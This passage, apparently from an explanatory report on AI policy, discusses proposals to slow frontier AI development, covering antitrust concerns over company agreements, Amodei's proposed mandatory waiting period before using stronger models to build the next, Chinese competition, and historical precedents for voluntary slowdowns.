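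Companies that agree among themselves to slow down might also be accused of acting as a cartel, a problem the biologists of 1974 did not have. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Amodei's proposed law would avoid this problem by requiring every leading American developer to wait, initially for about 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

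Such a law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). None of the four precedents shows rivals giving up a highly profitable technology for that long. Germline editing comes closest in duration, but hardly anyone was making money from it.
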